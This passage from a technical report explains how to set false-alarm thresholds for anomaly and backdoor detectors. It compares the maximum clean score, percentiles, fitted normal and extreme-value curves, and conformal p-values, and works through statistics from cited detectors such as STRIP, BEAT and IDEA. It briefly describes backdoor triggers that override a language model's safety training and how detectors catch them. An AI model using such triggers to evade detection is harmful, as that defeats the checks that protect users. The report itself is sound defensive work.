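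A rule that allows k clean scores above the threshold is less sensitive to malicious samples in the clean set. With 200 samples and k = 2, the threshold is the score at rank 198, the third highest. If two malicious samples take the top two ranks, the threshold is the highest clean score. This is higher than the company intended, because no clean scores lie above it instead of two. If three malicious samples take the top three ranks, the threshold is the lowest of their scores.

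Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out how contamination affects false alarms. Suppose the threshold part contains n₀ clean samples and n₁ malicious ones, and the company sets the threshold by rank for a target rate α. Let F be the share of those malicious samples that score at or below the threshold, on average. Then, averaged over many clean sets,

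false-positive rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) × (1 − α − F).

If malicious samples tend to score high, F is small and the subtracted term is positive, so the detector flags fewer clean inputs than the target allows. Suppose the target is 2%, and one of 200 samples is malicious and scores above the threshold. The bound is then 0.02 − (1/200) × 0.98, or about 1.5%. The threshold is higher than it needs to be, so the company misses some attacks.

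The effect reverses when F is greater than 1 − α, which happens if the malicious samples score lower than clean ones. They fill the low ranks and push the threshold down. Bashari and colleagues warn that this can raise the false-positive rate above the target, but because F can't exceed 1, their formula caps the excess at αn₁/(n₀ + 1). With ten low-scoring malicious samples among 200, the rate would rise from a 2% target to only about 2.1%. Low-scoring attacks are a much bigger problem in live traffic, where the detector will miss them.

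To test this, Bashari and colleagues used photographs from CIFAR10 as the clean inputs and images from six other collections as the contamination. They set thresholds on 3,000 samples with a target of 1% and averaged the results over 100 random splits. The last column gives detection rates relative to leaving the set unchanged.

| Treatment of the 3,000 samples | False-positive rate, 1% contaminated | 3% contaminated | 5% contaminated | Relative detection rate, 5% contaminated |
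|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave them as they are | 0.8% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| Remove the highest scores unchecked | 1.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% | 4.2 |
| Check the 50 highest and remove only the outliers | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.8% | 1.8 |
| Remove every outlier (ideal) | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.9% | 2.0 |
| Check 50 at random and use only the clean ones | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Removing the highest-scoring samples without checking them catches the most outliers, but it also removes clean samples that happen to score high, which raises the false-positive rate to as much as 3.6 times the target. This happened even though the researchers removed exactly as many samples as there were outliers, a number a real defender wouldn't know.

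Checking only the 50 highest scores gave most of the benefit of a perfectly clean set. At 5% contamination there were 150 outliers, so at least 100 remained, but the outliers that distort a 1% threshold are the ones with scores near the top. With images of textures as the outliers, the detection rate rose from 12.3% to about 21%, compared with about 22% for a perfectly clean set. The detector was weak in both cases, and treating the clean set differently won't fix that.

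In the last row, the company uses the same 50 checks to build a small, verified set. With at most 50 samples, no threshold can meet a 1% target, so the method flags nothing. A large set with a few mistakes was more useful here than a small perfect one, but with a 3% target and 5% contamination, the two caught about the same number of outliers.

These outliers were ordinary images from other collections, not designed to fool the detector. An attacker who can tamper with the stored samples could do more harm, which a later section discusses.

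The repair's guarantee is also weaker when the clean set is small. The theorem of Bashari and colleagues covers at most α(n + 1) checks and adds 1/(n₀ + 1) to the bound. With 3,000 samples and a 1% target, it covers 30 checks and adds about 0.03 percentage points. (They made 50 checks, more than the theorem covers, and the false-positive rate still stayed at or below 1%.) With 200 samples, it covers two checks and adds about half a percentage point. But a company with 200 samples can check them all again, which would take ten working days at 20 a day. The reviewer should remove only the samples that turn out to be malicious, because deleting clean ones that look odd would push the threshold too low.

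## Using the highest clean score as the threshold

The simplest way to set a threshold is to score every sample in the threshold part and take the highest score. If the company's 200 clean samples score between 0.02 and 0.61, the threshold is 0.61.

This rule is appealing because the detector flags none of the defender's clean samples and there is nothing to tune. A defender who can't decide between a false-alarm rate of 1% and one of 0.1% can still use it. Not choosing a rate is also the rule's main weakness, because the rate then depends on how many clean samples the defender has.

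### Detectors that use the rule

*BDetCLIP* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2024) uses the rule to find backdoor triggers in images sent to CLIP, a model that measures how well an image matches a text. It compares each image with two kinds of text for every class. One kind describes the class in detail, such as the colour and fins of a goldfish, and the other attaches an unrelated sentence to the class name. A clean image matches the two kinds to clearly different degrees, but the difference is much smaller for an image with a trigger, so a small difference is suspicious. The threshold is the smallest difference in a small set of clean images, which is the highest clean score if the sign is reversed so that high scores are suspicious.

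Niu and colleagues tested the score but not the threshold. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the average AUROC was between 0.946 and 0.975, depending on which class the attacker chose. A defender can't work out from those figures how many attacks the rule would catch. Niu and colleagues also introduce the rule in an appendix without saying how many clean images to use, although the false-positive rate depends on that number.

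Intrusion detectors have used this rule for longer. *Kitsune* (Mirsky, Doitshman and colleagues, 2018) describes a detector for network traffic that can run on a simple router. The detector consists of autoencoders, neural networks that learn to reproduce their own input. They have difficulty reproducing traffic unlike the training traffic, so the detector uses the reproduction error as its score. It records the highest score φ during training, then raises an alert whenever a later score reaches βφ, where the margin β is at least 1.

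Kitsune scores each packet before learning from it, which avoids the overly low scores that a model gives to samples it has already learned from. But the network has learned almost nothing when it scores the first packets, and a large error on one of them could leave the threshold too high. Mirsky and colleagues call using the plain maximum the "naive approach" and suggest fitting a curve to the scores as an alternative, which the next section covers.

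The rule is still used in research on provenance graphs, which record how the processes, files and network connections on a computer interact. *PIDSMaker* (Bilot, Jiang and Pasquier, 2026) presents a shared framework with versions of eight intrusion detectors that use these graphs. Its example configuration sets the threshold to the highest score in a period of benign activity. *Where the Numbers Come From* (Moon, Kim and Pyeon, 2026) lists four detectors that use the rule within the framework: Velox, Orthrus, Kairos and R-CAID. The original release of Kairos instead used fixed cut-offs of unexplained origin, and the original release of Orthrus set its threshold from the scores of the test data.

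Some researchers consider the maximum but choose a slightly lower threshold. *A Joint Reconstruction-Triplet Loss Autoencoder Approach Towards Unseen Attack Detection* (2025), which deals with attacks on vehicle networks, tries thresholds from the 90th percentile of the benign scores to the 100th, which is the maximum. The detector uses the 99th percentile in all the other trials.

### How many false alarms to expect

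If there are no ties, a new clean input that is exchangeable with the n clean samples has a 1/(n + 1) chance of scoring above them all, as in the earlier example with three clean scores. With 200 samples, the average false-positive rate is 1 in 201, or about 0.5%.

Bates and colleagues get the same number from p-values. With their scores reversed to match this report's convention, a new input's p-value is the fraction of the n + 1 scores (those of the n clean samples and its own) that are at least as high as its own. A clean input's p-value is equally likely to be any of 1/(n + 1), 2/(n + 1) and so on up to 1. The maximum rule flags an input only if its p-value is the smallest possible, 1/(n + 1), so it flags a clean input with probability 1/(n + 1).

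The figure of 0.5% is an average over many clean sets, and the company has only one. If its samples are independent draws from one source, it can work out the chance of an unlucky set. Let t be the score that a share α of clean inputs exceed. The true false-positive rate is above α only if the threshold is below t, which means that all n clean samples scored below t. Each does so with probability 1 − α, so

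P(true false-positive rate > α) = (1 − α)ⁿ.

*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) proves a more general formula that covers every rank, and this is its case for the highest rank. It holds for any continuous score distribution. If scores can tie, the true rate can only be lower. In an extreme case, one clean sample gets the maximum probability of exactly 1.00, and the detector never flags anything.

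Setting the probability to 5% and solving for α gives a rate that the company can be 95% confident of not exceeding:

α = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For example, if none of n patients in a drug trial has had a certain side effect, the true rate of that side effect may still be as high as 3/n.

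| Clean samples (n) | Average false-positive rate | 95% upper bound | Chance that the true rate exceeds 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8% | 13.9% | 82% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5.0% | 55% |
| 100 | 1.0% | 3.0% | 37% |
| 200 | 0.5% | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.004% |

The table has a row for 59 because Tong and colleagues give it as the smallest sample size that can keep the rate below 5% with 95% confidence.

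With 200 clean samples and 2,000 requests a day, the company in the running example would get about 10 false alarms a day on average, and its reviewer can check 20. But there is a 13% chance that its threshold will produce more than 20 a day, and the company can be 95% confident only that the number will stay below about 30. A much larger service that needed to keep its false alarm rate below 0.05% with the same confidence would need about 6,000 clean samples.

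Using the highest clean score as the threshold guarantees zero false alarms on the clean set, even if the detector gives every input a random number, so that zero does not measure the false alarm rate. To measure the rate, the company needs new clean samples. If it scores a second batch of 200, the highest of all 400 scores is equally likely to be in either batch, so there is a 50% chance of at least one false alarm. For the first day's 2,000 requests, the chance is 2,000/2,200, or 91%.

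An experiment by Moon and colleagues agrees fairly well with these formulas. They used one trained detector to score a day of benign activity with 111,331 nodes, where each node is a process, a file or a network connection. With the threshold at the highest score, the detector wrongly flagged 2 nodes in the test period. They then set the threshold to the highest score among 500 randomly drawn benign nodes, and repeated this 100 times. The median number of false alarms was 464, and the middle half of the draws gave between 203 and 869.

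The test period had about 281,500 benign nodes. The formulas predict an average of 2.5 false alarms with the full clean set. With 500 clean nodes, they predict a median of 390, and the middle half of outcomes falls between 162 and 779. The trained detector and the test scores did not change, so the increase from 2 to 464 false alarms came entirely from using a smaller clean set.

The formulas fail when the live inputs come from a different source than the clean set, and Moon and colleagues may have found such a case. They ran Kairos, which scores stretches of time, on 179 test windows. With the threshold at the highest benign score, about 5, it found all four attack windows but also flagged 38 of the 175 benign ones. A fixed cut-off of 100 found the same four attacks with one false alarm. A false-positive rate of 22% is too high to blame on bad luck unless the clean set was tiny, so benign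 activity had probably changed between the two periods. (A later section covers such changes.)

### Why more clean samples mean more missed attacks

Using more clean samples tends to raise the threshold, because the highest of 1,000 scores is usually higher than the highest of 100. The extra data therefore doesn't necessarily improve the threshold, as it normally would an estimate.

Suppose clean and malicious scores are both normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that the mean is 0 for clean scores and 3 for malicious ones. Such a detector is good, with an AUROC of 0.98. The table gives the average highest clean score for several sizes of clean set, and the share of malicious inputs that score above it.

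| Clean samples (n) | Average highest score | Detection rate at that threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.87 | 87% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 69% |
| 200 | 2.75 | 60% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 20% |

A company that checks 1,000 samples by hand instead of 100 therefore catches 40% of attacks instead of 69%. It gets fewer false alarms in return, but it may not have wanted that trade. If it could accept a false-positive rate of 1%, the right threshold would be 2.33, which catches 75% of attacks. The extra 900 samples would help it estimate that threshold more accurately, but under the maximum rule they only raise the threshold above it. Moon and colleagues write that the false-alarm rate is "set by the validation size rather than chosen".

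The result also depends heavily on luck. With 100 clean samples, the highest score falls between 1.89 and 3.28 in 90% of clean sets. The detection rate is 87% at the lower end of that range and 39% at the upper end. The company has no malicious samples, so it can't tell which end its threshold is near.

The same experiments by Moon and colleagues include a real case of good ranking with a threshold that is too high. They trained Velox five times on data from one computer and measured how close to the top of the list the attacks ranked, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two of the runs scored 0.66. Yet with the threshold at the highest benign score, each of those two flagged two benign nodes and no malicious ones. (These runs used Velox's released code, which had an error in the way it prepared its inputs. When Moon and colleagues corrected the error, the ranking became far worse, so the corrected runs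 are no use for this comparison.)

### Heavy tails and safety margins

The normal distribution is a mild case because extremely high scores are so rare that the maximum rises slowly as the sample grows. Some detectors give heavy-tailed scores, where a few clean inputs score many times higher than the rest.

Suppose the share of clean inputs that score above x is 1/x², for any x above 1. Then 1% of clean inputs score above 10, and one in 10,000 scores above 100. The median highest score is about 12 with 100 samples and 38 with 1,000. A score of 20 is higher than 99.75% of clean scores. The detector has a 78% chance of catching an attack with that score if the threshold is the highest score from 100 clean samples, but only an 8% chance if it is the highest from 1,000.

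The false-positive rates in the first table are the same for these scores as for normal ones, because they depend only on ranks, but the detection rate is lower. A company can roughly gauge the problem by looking at the top few clean scores. If the highest is 38 and the next two are 25 and 19, the threshold depends largely on which extreme input happened to be in the sample.

A safety margin like Kitsune's makes sense when there are so many inputs that even a tiny false-positive rate causes frequent false alarms. Mirsky and colleagues trained on a million packets. If packets were exchangeable, using the highest training score as the threshold, with no margin, would give a false-positive rate of about one in a million. But one type of camera in their test network sent 350 packets a second, so a single camera would cause a false alarm about every 48 minutes.

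But the effect of a margin depends on the shape of the tail. With normal scores and a threshold of 2.51, a margin of 1.2 raises the threshold to 3.01, which cuts the false-positive rate from 0.6% to 0.13% and the detection rate from 69% to 50%. With the heavy-tailed scores above, the same margin divides the false-positive rate by 1.2², a reduction of only 31%. A defender who doesn't know the shape of the tail can't predict the margin's effect, and small clean sets contain few samples from the tail.

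Multiplying also fails when the highest clean score is negative. For example, STRIP's highest clean score on CIFAR10 was −0.029. Multiplying it by 1.2 gives −0.035, which lowers the threshold and causes more false alarms. For negative scores, the margin has to be added instead.

### Whether to remove an odd sample

Suppose 199 of the company's 200 clean samples are English prompts with scores up to 0.6, and the other is a harmless question in Welsh that scores 0.9. That one sample raises the threshold from 0.6 to 0.9, so the company may be tempted to delete the question.

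If the Welsh question came from a random sample of the traffic, it is evidence about real users and should stay in the sample. One Welsh question in 200 samples gives an estimate of about 0.5% of requests, although the true share could easily be 2%. With a threshold of 0.6, the detector might flag almost every request in Welsh.

Deleting the highest score lowers the threshold from rank 200 to rank 199. If the company always does this, its average false-positive rate doubles from 1/201 to 2/201, or about 1%, and the chance that the true rate exceeds 1% rises from 13% to 40%. The company may accept this because the lower threshold catches more attacks. But if it treats the remaining 199 samples as an ordinary clean set, it will wrongly expect a rate of 0.5%. Deletion also tends to continue, because the next-highest score may then look odd too. After five deletions, the average rate is about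 3%.

A company can safely remove a sample if the reason is unrelated to its score and would also keep such an input from reaching the detector in live use. For example, if the service rejects damaged files before they reach the detector, they don't belong in the clean set. The company should look for them among all 200 samples, including those with low scores. A high score is a good reason to check whether a sample is malicious, but not to delete it without checking, as the tests by Bashari and colleagues showed.

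If the odd sample is legitimate, the company can block inputs that score above 0.9 and send those between 0.6 and 0.9 to the reviewer. On average, 1 in 201 clean inputs falls between the two highest clean scores, so the reviewer would get about 10 more requests a day. The Welsh speakers would get an answer after a delay, and the reviewer might catch the attacks in that range. The company could also decide, before looking at the scores, to allow a few clean samples above the threshold, so that no single sample can set it.

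### When the maximum is a reasonable choice

The rule is easiest to defend when there are very few clean samples. With 20, the highest score gives an average false-positive rate of 4.8%, and the second highest gives 9.5%, so the highest is the best choice for a company with a target of 5% or less. Xian and colleagues also resort to the highest score in some cases, as a later section explains. The company should still tell its users or managers that the false-positive rate could be as high as 13.9%.

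This threshold also suits services where a false alarm does much more harm than a missed attack. A high threshold is sensible if a flag automatically suspends a customer's account and another defence can still stop the attack later. Extra clean samples lower the bound on the false-alarm rate, from 3% with 100 samples to 0.3% with 1,000, but the company should expect to miss more attacks as the set grows. If even 0.3% is too much, it may need to add a margin to the maximum.

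The choice of rule hardly matters when clean and malicious scores are far apart, as they were for STRIP with one of the triggers on CIFAR10. But in the normal example, the mean malicious score would have to be about 5.6 instead of 3 for the detector to catch 99% of attacks at the average threshold from 1,000 clean samples. A defender can't measure the gap for an attack nobody has seen, and STRIP had no gap against WaNet. A company with several hundred clean samples and a target rate will usually catch more attacks if it sets the threshold for that rate.

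## Using a percentile or a fitted curve as the threshold

A company that has chosen a target false-positive rate can sort the clean scores and set the threshold at a percentile, such as the score that 95% of them don't exceed. It can also assume that clean scores follow a known type of curve, fit that curve to its samples, and set the threshold where the top 5% or 1% of the curve begins.

A percentile threshold requires only that the clean samples be exchangeable with live traffic. A fitted curve must also match the shape of the score distribution, but it can give a threshold above every score the company has seen.

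### Cutting at a percentile

Yi and colleagues use a percentile as the threshold in BEAT, which looks for triggers that override a language model's safety training. BEAT takes a harmful request that the model reliably refuses and runs it with and without the incoming prompt attached. It samples ten short replies in each case and scores how much the two sets differ. The score is low for an ordinary prompt, because the model still refuses, and high for a triggered prompt, because the model tends to stop refusing.

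They scored 100 harmless prompts, half of their set, and used the 95th percentile of those scores as the threshold. They measured false positives on the other half.

| Model | Source of the attack prompts | Detection rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 100% | 5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MaliciousInstruct | 100% | 5% |
| Mistral-7B | AdvBench | 100% | 8% |
| Mistral-7B | MaliciousInstruct | 99% | 7% |

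Detection was nearly perfect, with an average AUROC of about 0.996, because the scores of clean and malicious inputs lie so far apart. The false-positive rate was less reliable. At 2,000 requests a day, a rate of 8% instead of the intended 5% means 160 false alarms rather than 100.

Part of the excess comes from the rule itself. Six of the 101 equally likely positions for a new clean score lie above rank 95, so the average rate is 6/101, or 5.9%. In general, a threshold with k of n clean scores above it has an average rate of (k + 1)/(n + 1). The rest is luck, both in the 100 prompts that set the threshold and in the prompts that test it. With 100 of each, the measured rate has a standard deviation of about 3.3 percentage points, so 8% is no surprise. (The next section works out how far the true rate can stray.)

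For the company in the running example, the 99th percentile of 200 scores is the score of rank 198. Using that score as the threshold gives an average false alarm rate of 3/201, or about 1.5%. This is about 30 false alarms a day, and the reviewer can check only 20.

Some recent detectors use even fewer clean samples. *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models* examines the written reasoning of models that answer questions about images. Without the trigger, a model tends to change its answer only after a stretch of uncertainty, while a triggered model can drop a confident answer with hardly any. The threshold is a percentile of the scores from 50 clean pieces of reasoning by the same model on the same kind of task. No threshold can leave exactly 5% of 50 scores above it, because that would be two and a half scores. With two scores above the threshold,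 the average false positive rate is 5.9%, and with three it is 7.8%.

*TED-LaST* (2025) sets a separate threshold for each class, aiming to reject 5% of that class's clean samples, which is one image in a class with 20. *TED++* (Le, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tracks how an image's nearest neighbours change from layer to layer of the network. With only two clean images for each of ten classes, its score had an average AUROC of 0.946 on CIFAR10. Those 20 images were enough to build a good score, but too few to set a threshold aimed at rejecting 1% of clean samples.

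More samples don't help if they differ from the inputs the detector will check. *PSBD* (Li, Chen and colleagues) searches a training set for poisoned images, using a threshold that flags 25% of a separate clean set. For CIFAR10, the clean set had 2,500 images, so sampling error should move the rate by only about one percentage point. Yet across three datasets and seven attacks, the detector flagged between 3.9% and 22.2% of the clean training images. The model had trained on those images but not on the separate clean set, which probably explains why the rates were below 25%.

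*Backdoor as Probe* (2026) takes a similar risk by using one threshold, 1.93, for every dataset. That threshold is the 95th percentile of clean ImageNet scores, so the false-positive rate on other datasets is not guaranteed to be 5%.

### Adding standard deviations to the mean

The most common fitted rule sets the threshold h standard deviations above the mean of the clean scores. If the scores follow a normal curve, h = 1.64 gives a false-positive rate of 5%, h = 2.33 gives 1% and h = 3.09 gives 0.1%.

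Gao and colleagues set STRIP's threshold this way in 2019, after judging from plots that the entropies of clean images were roughly normal. For handwritten digits, the mean score was −0.196 and the standard deviation was 0.074. The 1% threshold is −0.196 + 2.33 × 0.074, or about −0.024, which matches their −0.026 up to rounding. The 1% rate therefore comes from the fitted curve rather than from counting flagged digits.

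At lower rates, the fitted curve gives an unusable threshold. For a rate of 0.05%, h is 3.29 and the threshold is about +0.047. Entropy is never negative, so no score can exceed 0, and the detector would never flag anything. Gao and colleagues noticed the problem and left that rate out. By the same arithmetic, the detector would flag nothing at any target below about 0.4%. The curve seems to fit CIFAR10 better. The most suspicious of 2,000 clean images scored 3.1 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 3.4 expected from a normal curve.

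*Distilling Cognitive Backdoor Patterns Within an Image* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2023) uses the same kind of rule with a different score. Its method, cognitive distillation, looks for the smallest part of an image that still produces the model's output. In an image with a trigger, this part is unusually small, even when the trigger covers the whole image. The threshold lies γ standard deviations from the mean score of a small clean set, and the defender chooses γ. When Li and colleagues ran the method on CIFAR10 training data, it flagged 15.7% of clean images on average, which is about the share of a normal distribution that lies more than one standard deviation to one side of the mean.

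In *Differential Analysis of Triggers and Benign Features for Black-Box DNN Backdoor Detection*, Fu, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2023) choose the number of standard deviations, h, by trial. To compute their score, they paste parts of the incoming image into 30 clean images and parts of the clean images into the incoming one, add noise, and observe the predictions. They then vary h and count how many of a second set of 100 clean images the detector flags. A defender without a second set can use "any reasonable number" for h.

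With the second set, this method is equivalent to using a percentile. Raising h moves the threshold above more of the clean scores, and an h that flags five of the 100 puts the threshold where the 95th percentile would, whether or not the scores follow a normal curve. Without the second set, the mean and standard deviation come from the same 30 images that trained the detector, so the threshold would probably be too low even if the scores followed a normal curve.

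Across 15 attacks, the false-positive rate ranged from 0.83% to 11.2% and exceeded 5% in four cases. The detection rate ranged from 87% to 100%. For one trigger, a pair of sunglasses added to photographs of faces, Fu and colleagues report that a different threshold would have cut the attack's success rate from 8.45% to 0.9% while lowering accuracy on clean photographs from 97.3% to 95%. A defender who has never seen the sunglasses can't know that changing the threshold would have these effects.

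### A threshold for each model or one for all

The simplest version of the rule sets the threshold without using standard deviations. Liu and colleagues tested it on TeCo, their 2023 detector. TeCo corrupts an image in 15 ways, such as blur, fog and noise, at five increasing strengths. For each kind of corruption, it records the strength at which the model's prediction changes, and the score is the standard deviation of those strengths. Predictions for clean images tend to change at similar strengths, while a trigger often keeps working under some corruptions and not others.

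They compared three ways to set the threshold: the mean score of a few clean images for each model, one threshold shared by all models under attack, and a constant chosen in advance. They got the shared threshold by averaging the best threshold for each attack, which a defender can't do without malicious samples. The table gives accuracy averaged over five image datasets, with about as many triggered images as clean ones.

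| Threshold | Clean images used | Accuracy, convolutional networks | Accuracy, vision transformers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean clean score | 1 | 89.9% | 86.3% |
| Mean clean score | 10 | 89.9% | 89.5% |
| Mean clean score | 50 | 90.5% | 88.9% |
| Shared, chosen using attacks | None | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| Constant of 1 | None | 79.2% | 78.7% |
| Constant of 0.5 | None | 78.5% | 78.1% |

A single clean image from the right model helped more than knowledge of the attacks. Liu and colleagues nevertheless argue that TeCo needs no clean data, because a constant threshold of 1 performs similarly. That seems to overstate the similarity, since the constant roughly doubles the error rate for convolutional networks, from about 10% to 21%. The constant also works much better on some datasets than on others. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, its accuracy for those networks was 65%, compared with 96%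 for the mean of the clean scores.

But accuracy on a balanced test doesn't determine the false alarm rate. A detector with 90.5% accuracy could catch every triggered image and still flag 19% of clean ones, which would be 380 false alarms a day for the company. The mean is also a strange choice of threshold, because if clean scores were symmetric, half of them would exceed it and accuracy could not go much above 75%. The rule works for TeCo because its scores are skewed. The results for a constant of 0 imply that around 40% or more of clean images score exactly 0. A detector with a different distribution of scores could do far worse under the same rule.

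### What goes wrong when scores are skewed

Many scores can't fall below zero but can rise a long way above it. Suppose clean scores are lognormal, meaning their logarithms follow a normal curve, here with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half of the scores are below 1, but a few large ones pull the mean up to 1.65 and the standard deviation to 2.16. The table shows what happens if the company fits a normal curve to the scores themselves, even when it has enough samples to know their mean and standard deviation exactly.

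| Target rate | Threshold from the normal curve | True false-positive rate | Correct threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.20 | 5.0% | 5.18 |
| 1% | 6.68 | 2.9% | 10.2 |
| 0.1% | 8.33 | 1.7% | 22.0 |

At a target of 1%, the detector flags almost three times as many clean inputs as intended, or 58 a day instead of 20. At 0.1%, it flags 17 times as many. At 5%, the wrong curve happens to give almost exactly the right threshold, so a company that tested its fit only there would not notice the error.

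Fitting the normal curve to the logarithms of the scores fixes the problem here, and gives a 1% threshold of e^2.33, or about 10.2. A percentile doesn't need this correction, because taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the scores. The same caution applies to fitting a curve to Kitsune's scores, since reconstruction errors can't be negative either.

If the company knows nothing about the shape of the clean-score distribution, the mean and standard deviation guarantee very little. By Cantelli's inequality, at most 1/(1 + h²) of clean scores lie more than h standard deviations above the mean. For h = 2.33, that bound is about 16%. Guaranteeing that at most 1% of clean scores exceed the threshold, whatever the distribution's shape, requires an h of about 10, and a threshold that high would miss most attacks.

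### When a fitted curve is the better choice

A fitted curve is useful when the clean set is too small for a percentile to reach the target false-positive rate. Suppose the company has 50 clean samples, a target of 1%, and normally distributed scores. Setting the threshold at the highest score gives an average false-positive rate of 2%, and no percentile can do better. Setting it at the mean plus 2.33 standard deviations gives about 1.3%. (The excess over 1% arises because the company has to estimate the mean and standard deviation, and raising h from 2.33 to 2.43 would correct for it.) With 20 samples, the averages are 4.8% for the highest score and about 1.7% for the fit.

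The fitted threshold also varies less from one clean set to another, because it depends on all 50 scores rather than only the highest. In about two-thirds of clean sets, its actual false-positive rate is between 0.5% and 2%. When the highest score is the threshold, the corresponding range is 0.35% to 3.6%.

A threshold from a fitted curve depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, and 50 samples can't confirm that shape in the tail, where the threshold sits. They would show if the scores followed a lognormal curve like the one above, because the mean would be far above the median. But they might well miss a small group like the Welsh speakers in the earlier example. If 2% of clean requests come from such a group, there is a 36% chance that none of the 50 samples does, and the other 98% of requests could still fit a normal curve perfectly.

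The company needs at least several hundred clean scores to check the top 1% of a curve directly, and with that many it could use a percentile instead. A plot of its own 50 scores isn't enough to show that the curve fits there. Relying on the curve with 50 samples is reasonable if the detector's supplier has scored thousands of clean inputs from similar services and the same curve fitted all of them up to the target rate.

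### Fitting only the highest scores

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes such as floods, avoids having to fit the whole curve. The usual method, called peaks over threshold, starts from a fairly high level u and looks only at the scores above it. If u is high enough, then for a wide range of distributions the amounts by which scores exceed u roughly follow a generalised Pareto distribution:

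P(score > t, given score > u) ≈ (1 + ξ(t − u)/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ the heaviness of the tail. A positive ξ means that very high scores are fairly common, a negative one means that scores have an upper limit, and as ξ approaches 0 the tail becomes exponential. If n_u of the n clean scores exceed u, the threshold for a target rate α is

t = u + (σ/ξ) × [(αn/n_u)^(−ξ) − 1].

Choosing u is difficult. If it is too low, the scores above it include ordinary ones that may not follow the formula. If it is too high, too few scores remain for the fit, as *Beyond Static Thresholds* (2025) warns in a study of mobile networks. *FourStat* (2026), which compares ways of setting thresholds for time series, also notes that the method needs careful tuning and enough scores above u.

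*Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding* (2026) fits a curve to the top 2% of scores and requires at least 30 scores in that group, which takes about 1,500 clean scores in total. But its target rate is 1%, and about 15 of those 1,500 scores already lie above the 99th percentile, so simple counting would work too.

The fitted curve is more useful at false-positive rates too low to measure by counting clean samples. *Dimension-Calibrated Unexplained Mass* (2026) notes that the method can in principle reach rates below 1/n, but tests it only at 1% and 0.1%, with the plain percentile as a comparison. A defender with a small clean set would most like to reach the rates below 1/n.

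With 200 samples, the company would have to use the top 15% to get 30 scores above u. Suppose the true tail is exponential and the formula holds perfectly above u. For a target of 1%, the usual error formulas put the true false-positive rate between about 0.6% and 1.7% in two-thirds of clean sets. That is slightly better than the range for the 99th percentile, which is about 0.7% to 2.3%. For a target of 0.05%, the range is roughly 0.006% to 0.45%, so the company could get nine times as many false alarms as it planned for, or set the threshold so high that it misses attacks needlessly. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) calls such a threshold "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee", and recommends checking it on samples that the fit didn't use.

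A company can also use the fitted curve to compute the scores, then set the threshold by rank. *IDEA* (2026) does this to detect backdoors in AI agents that operate apps through the screen. It fits a model of clean behaviour to one part of the clean data and uses that model to score inputs. It then sets the threshold from the ranked scores of another part. If the curve is wrong, the detector can miss more backdoors, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

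## Choosing the rank so that the false-positive rate is bounded

If a company sets its threshold at the score of a given rank, it can calculate how likely the detector's false-positive rate is to exceed the target rate, α. For that rank, the calculation depends only on α and the size of the threshold part, n. It works for any detector and any distribution of scores, so the company doesn't have to fit a curve to the scores.

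The calculation can support two guarantees. The average guarantee is that the false-positive rate, averaged over all the clean sets the company might have drawn, is at most α. The single-set guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rate is at most α for the clean set the company did draw.

### Why an average is not enough for one clean set

Suppose 100 companies each draw their own 100 clean samples and set a threshold for a 5% target. Their false-positive rates can average 5% even if some companies have a rate of 2% and others 9%. With 2,000 clean requests a day, a company at 9% gets about 180 false alarms a day instead of 100. More traffic won't bring its rate down to 5%, because the detector compares every input with the same threshold until the company changes it.

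Bates and colleagues describe a company in this position, which has paid for one expensive clean set and must rely on it. They write that a guarantee that holds on average over different users "may not feel fully satisfactory for any one of them". *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) makes the same objection in medicine and questions whether the average guarantee has much clinical relevance.

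The average guarantee is enough for some defenders. A supplier that sets thresholds for hundreds of customers, each with its own clean set, may care mainly about the total number of false alarms. A company that draws a new clean set every week will have more false alarms than average in some weeks and fewer in others, and these differences will roughly cancel out.

Sharing one clean set causes a further problem for a defender who tests inputs in batches. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine the evidence from many tests, can check whether a batch contains any outliers. It assumes that the tests are independent, but an unlucky clean set makes every input in the batch look more suspicious. Bates and colleagues calculate that, with large samples and a batch three times the size of the clean set, a test meant to give a false alarm for 5% of clean batches gives one for 20.5%.

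### The average guarantee

The usual way to get the average guarantee is with the p-values from the section on the highest clean score. Statisticians call them conformal p-values, after conformal prediction, a family of methods that use ranks to make guarantees about new data. For a new input with score s,

p = (1 + number of clean scores that are at least s) / (n + 1).

The extra 1 counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that scored above all the clean samples would get a p-value of 0, which would overstate the evidence. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* explains that the correction makes the guarantee exact for small samples as well as large ones.

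The detector flags the input if p is at most α. Let l be (n + 1)α rounded down to a whole number. The rule is the same as using the l-th highest clean score, which has rank n + 1 − l, as the threshold. With 100 samples and a 5% target, (n + 1)α is 5.05, so l is 5 and the threshold is the score of rank 96. Four clean scores lie above it, and the average false-positive rate is 5/101, just under 5%.

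If α is below 1/(n + 1), l is 0 and the detector can't flag anything. Thai and Nguyen (2026) ran into this limit in *How Many Categories Are Enough?* with detectors that look for faulty products using only a few images of good ones. With four such images, the lowest possible p-value is 1/5, so a detector with a 5% false-positive target would miss every faulty product.

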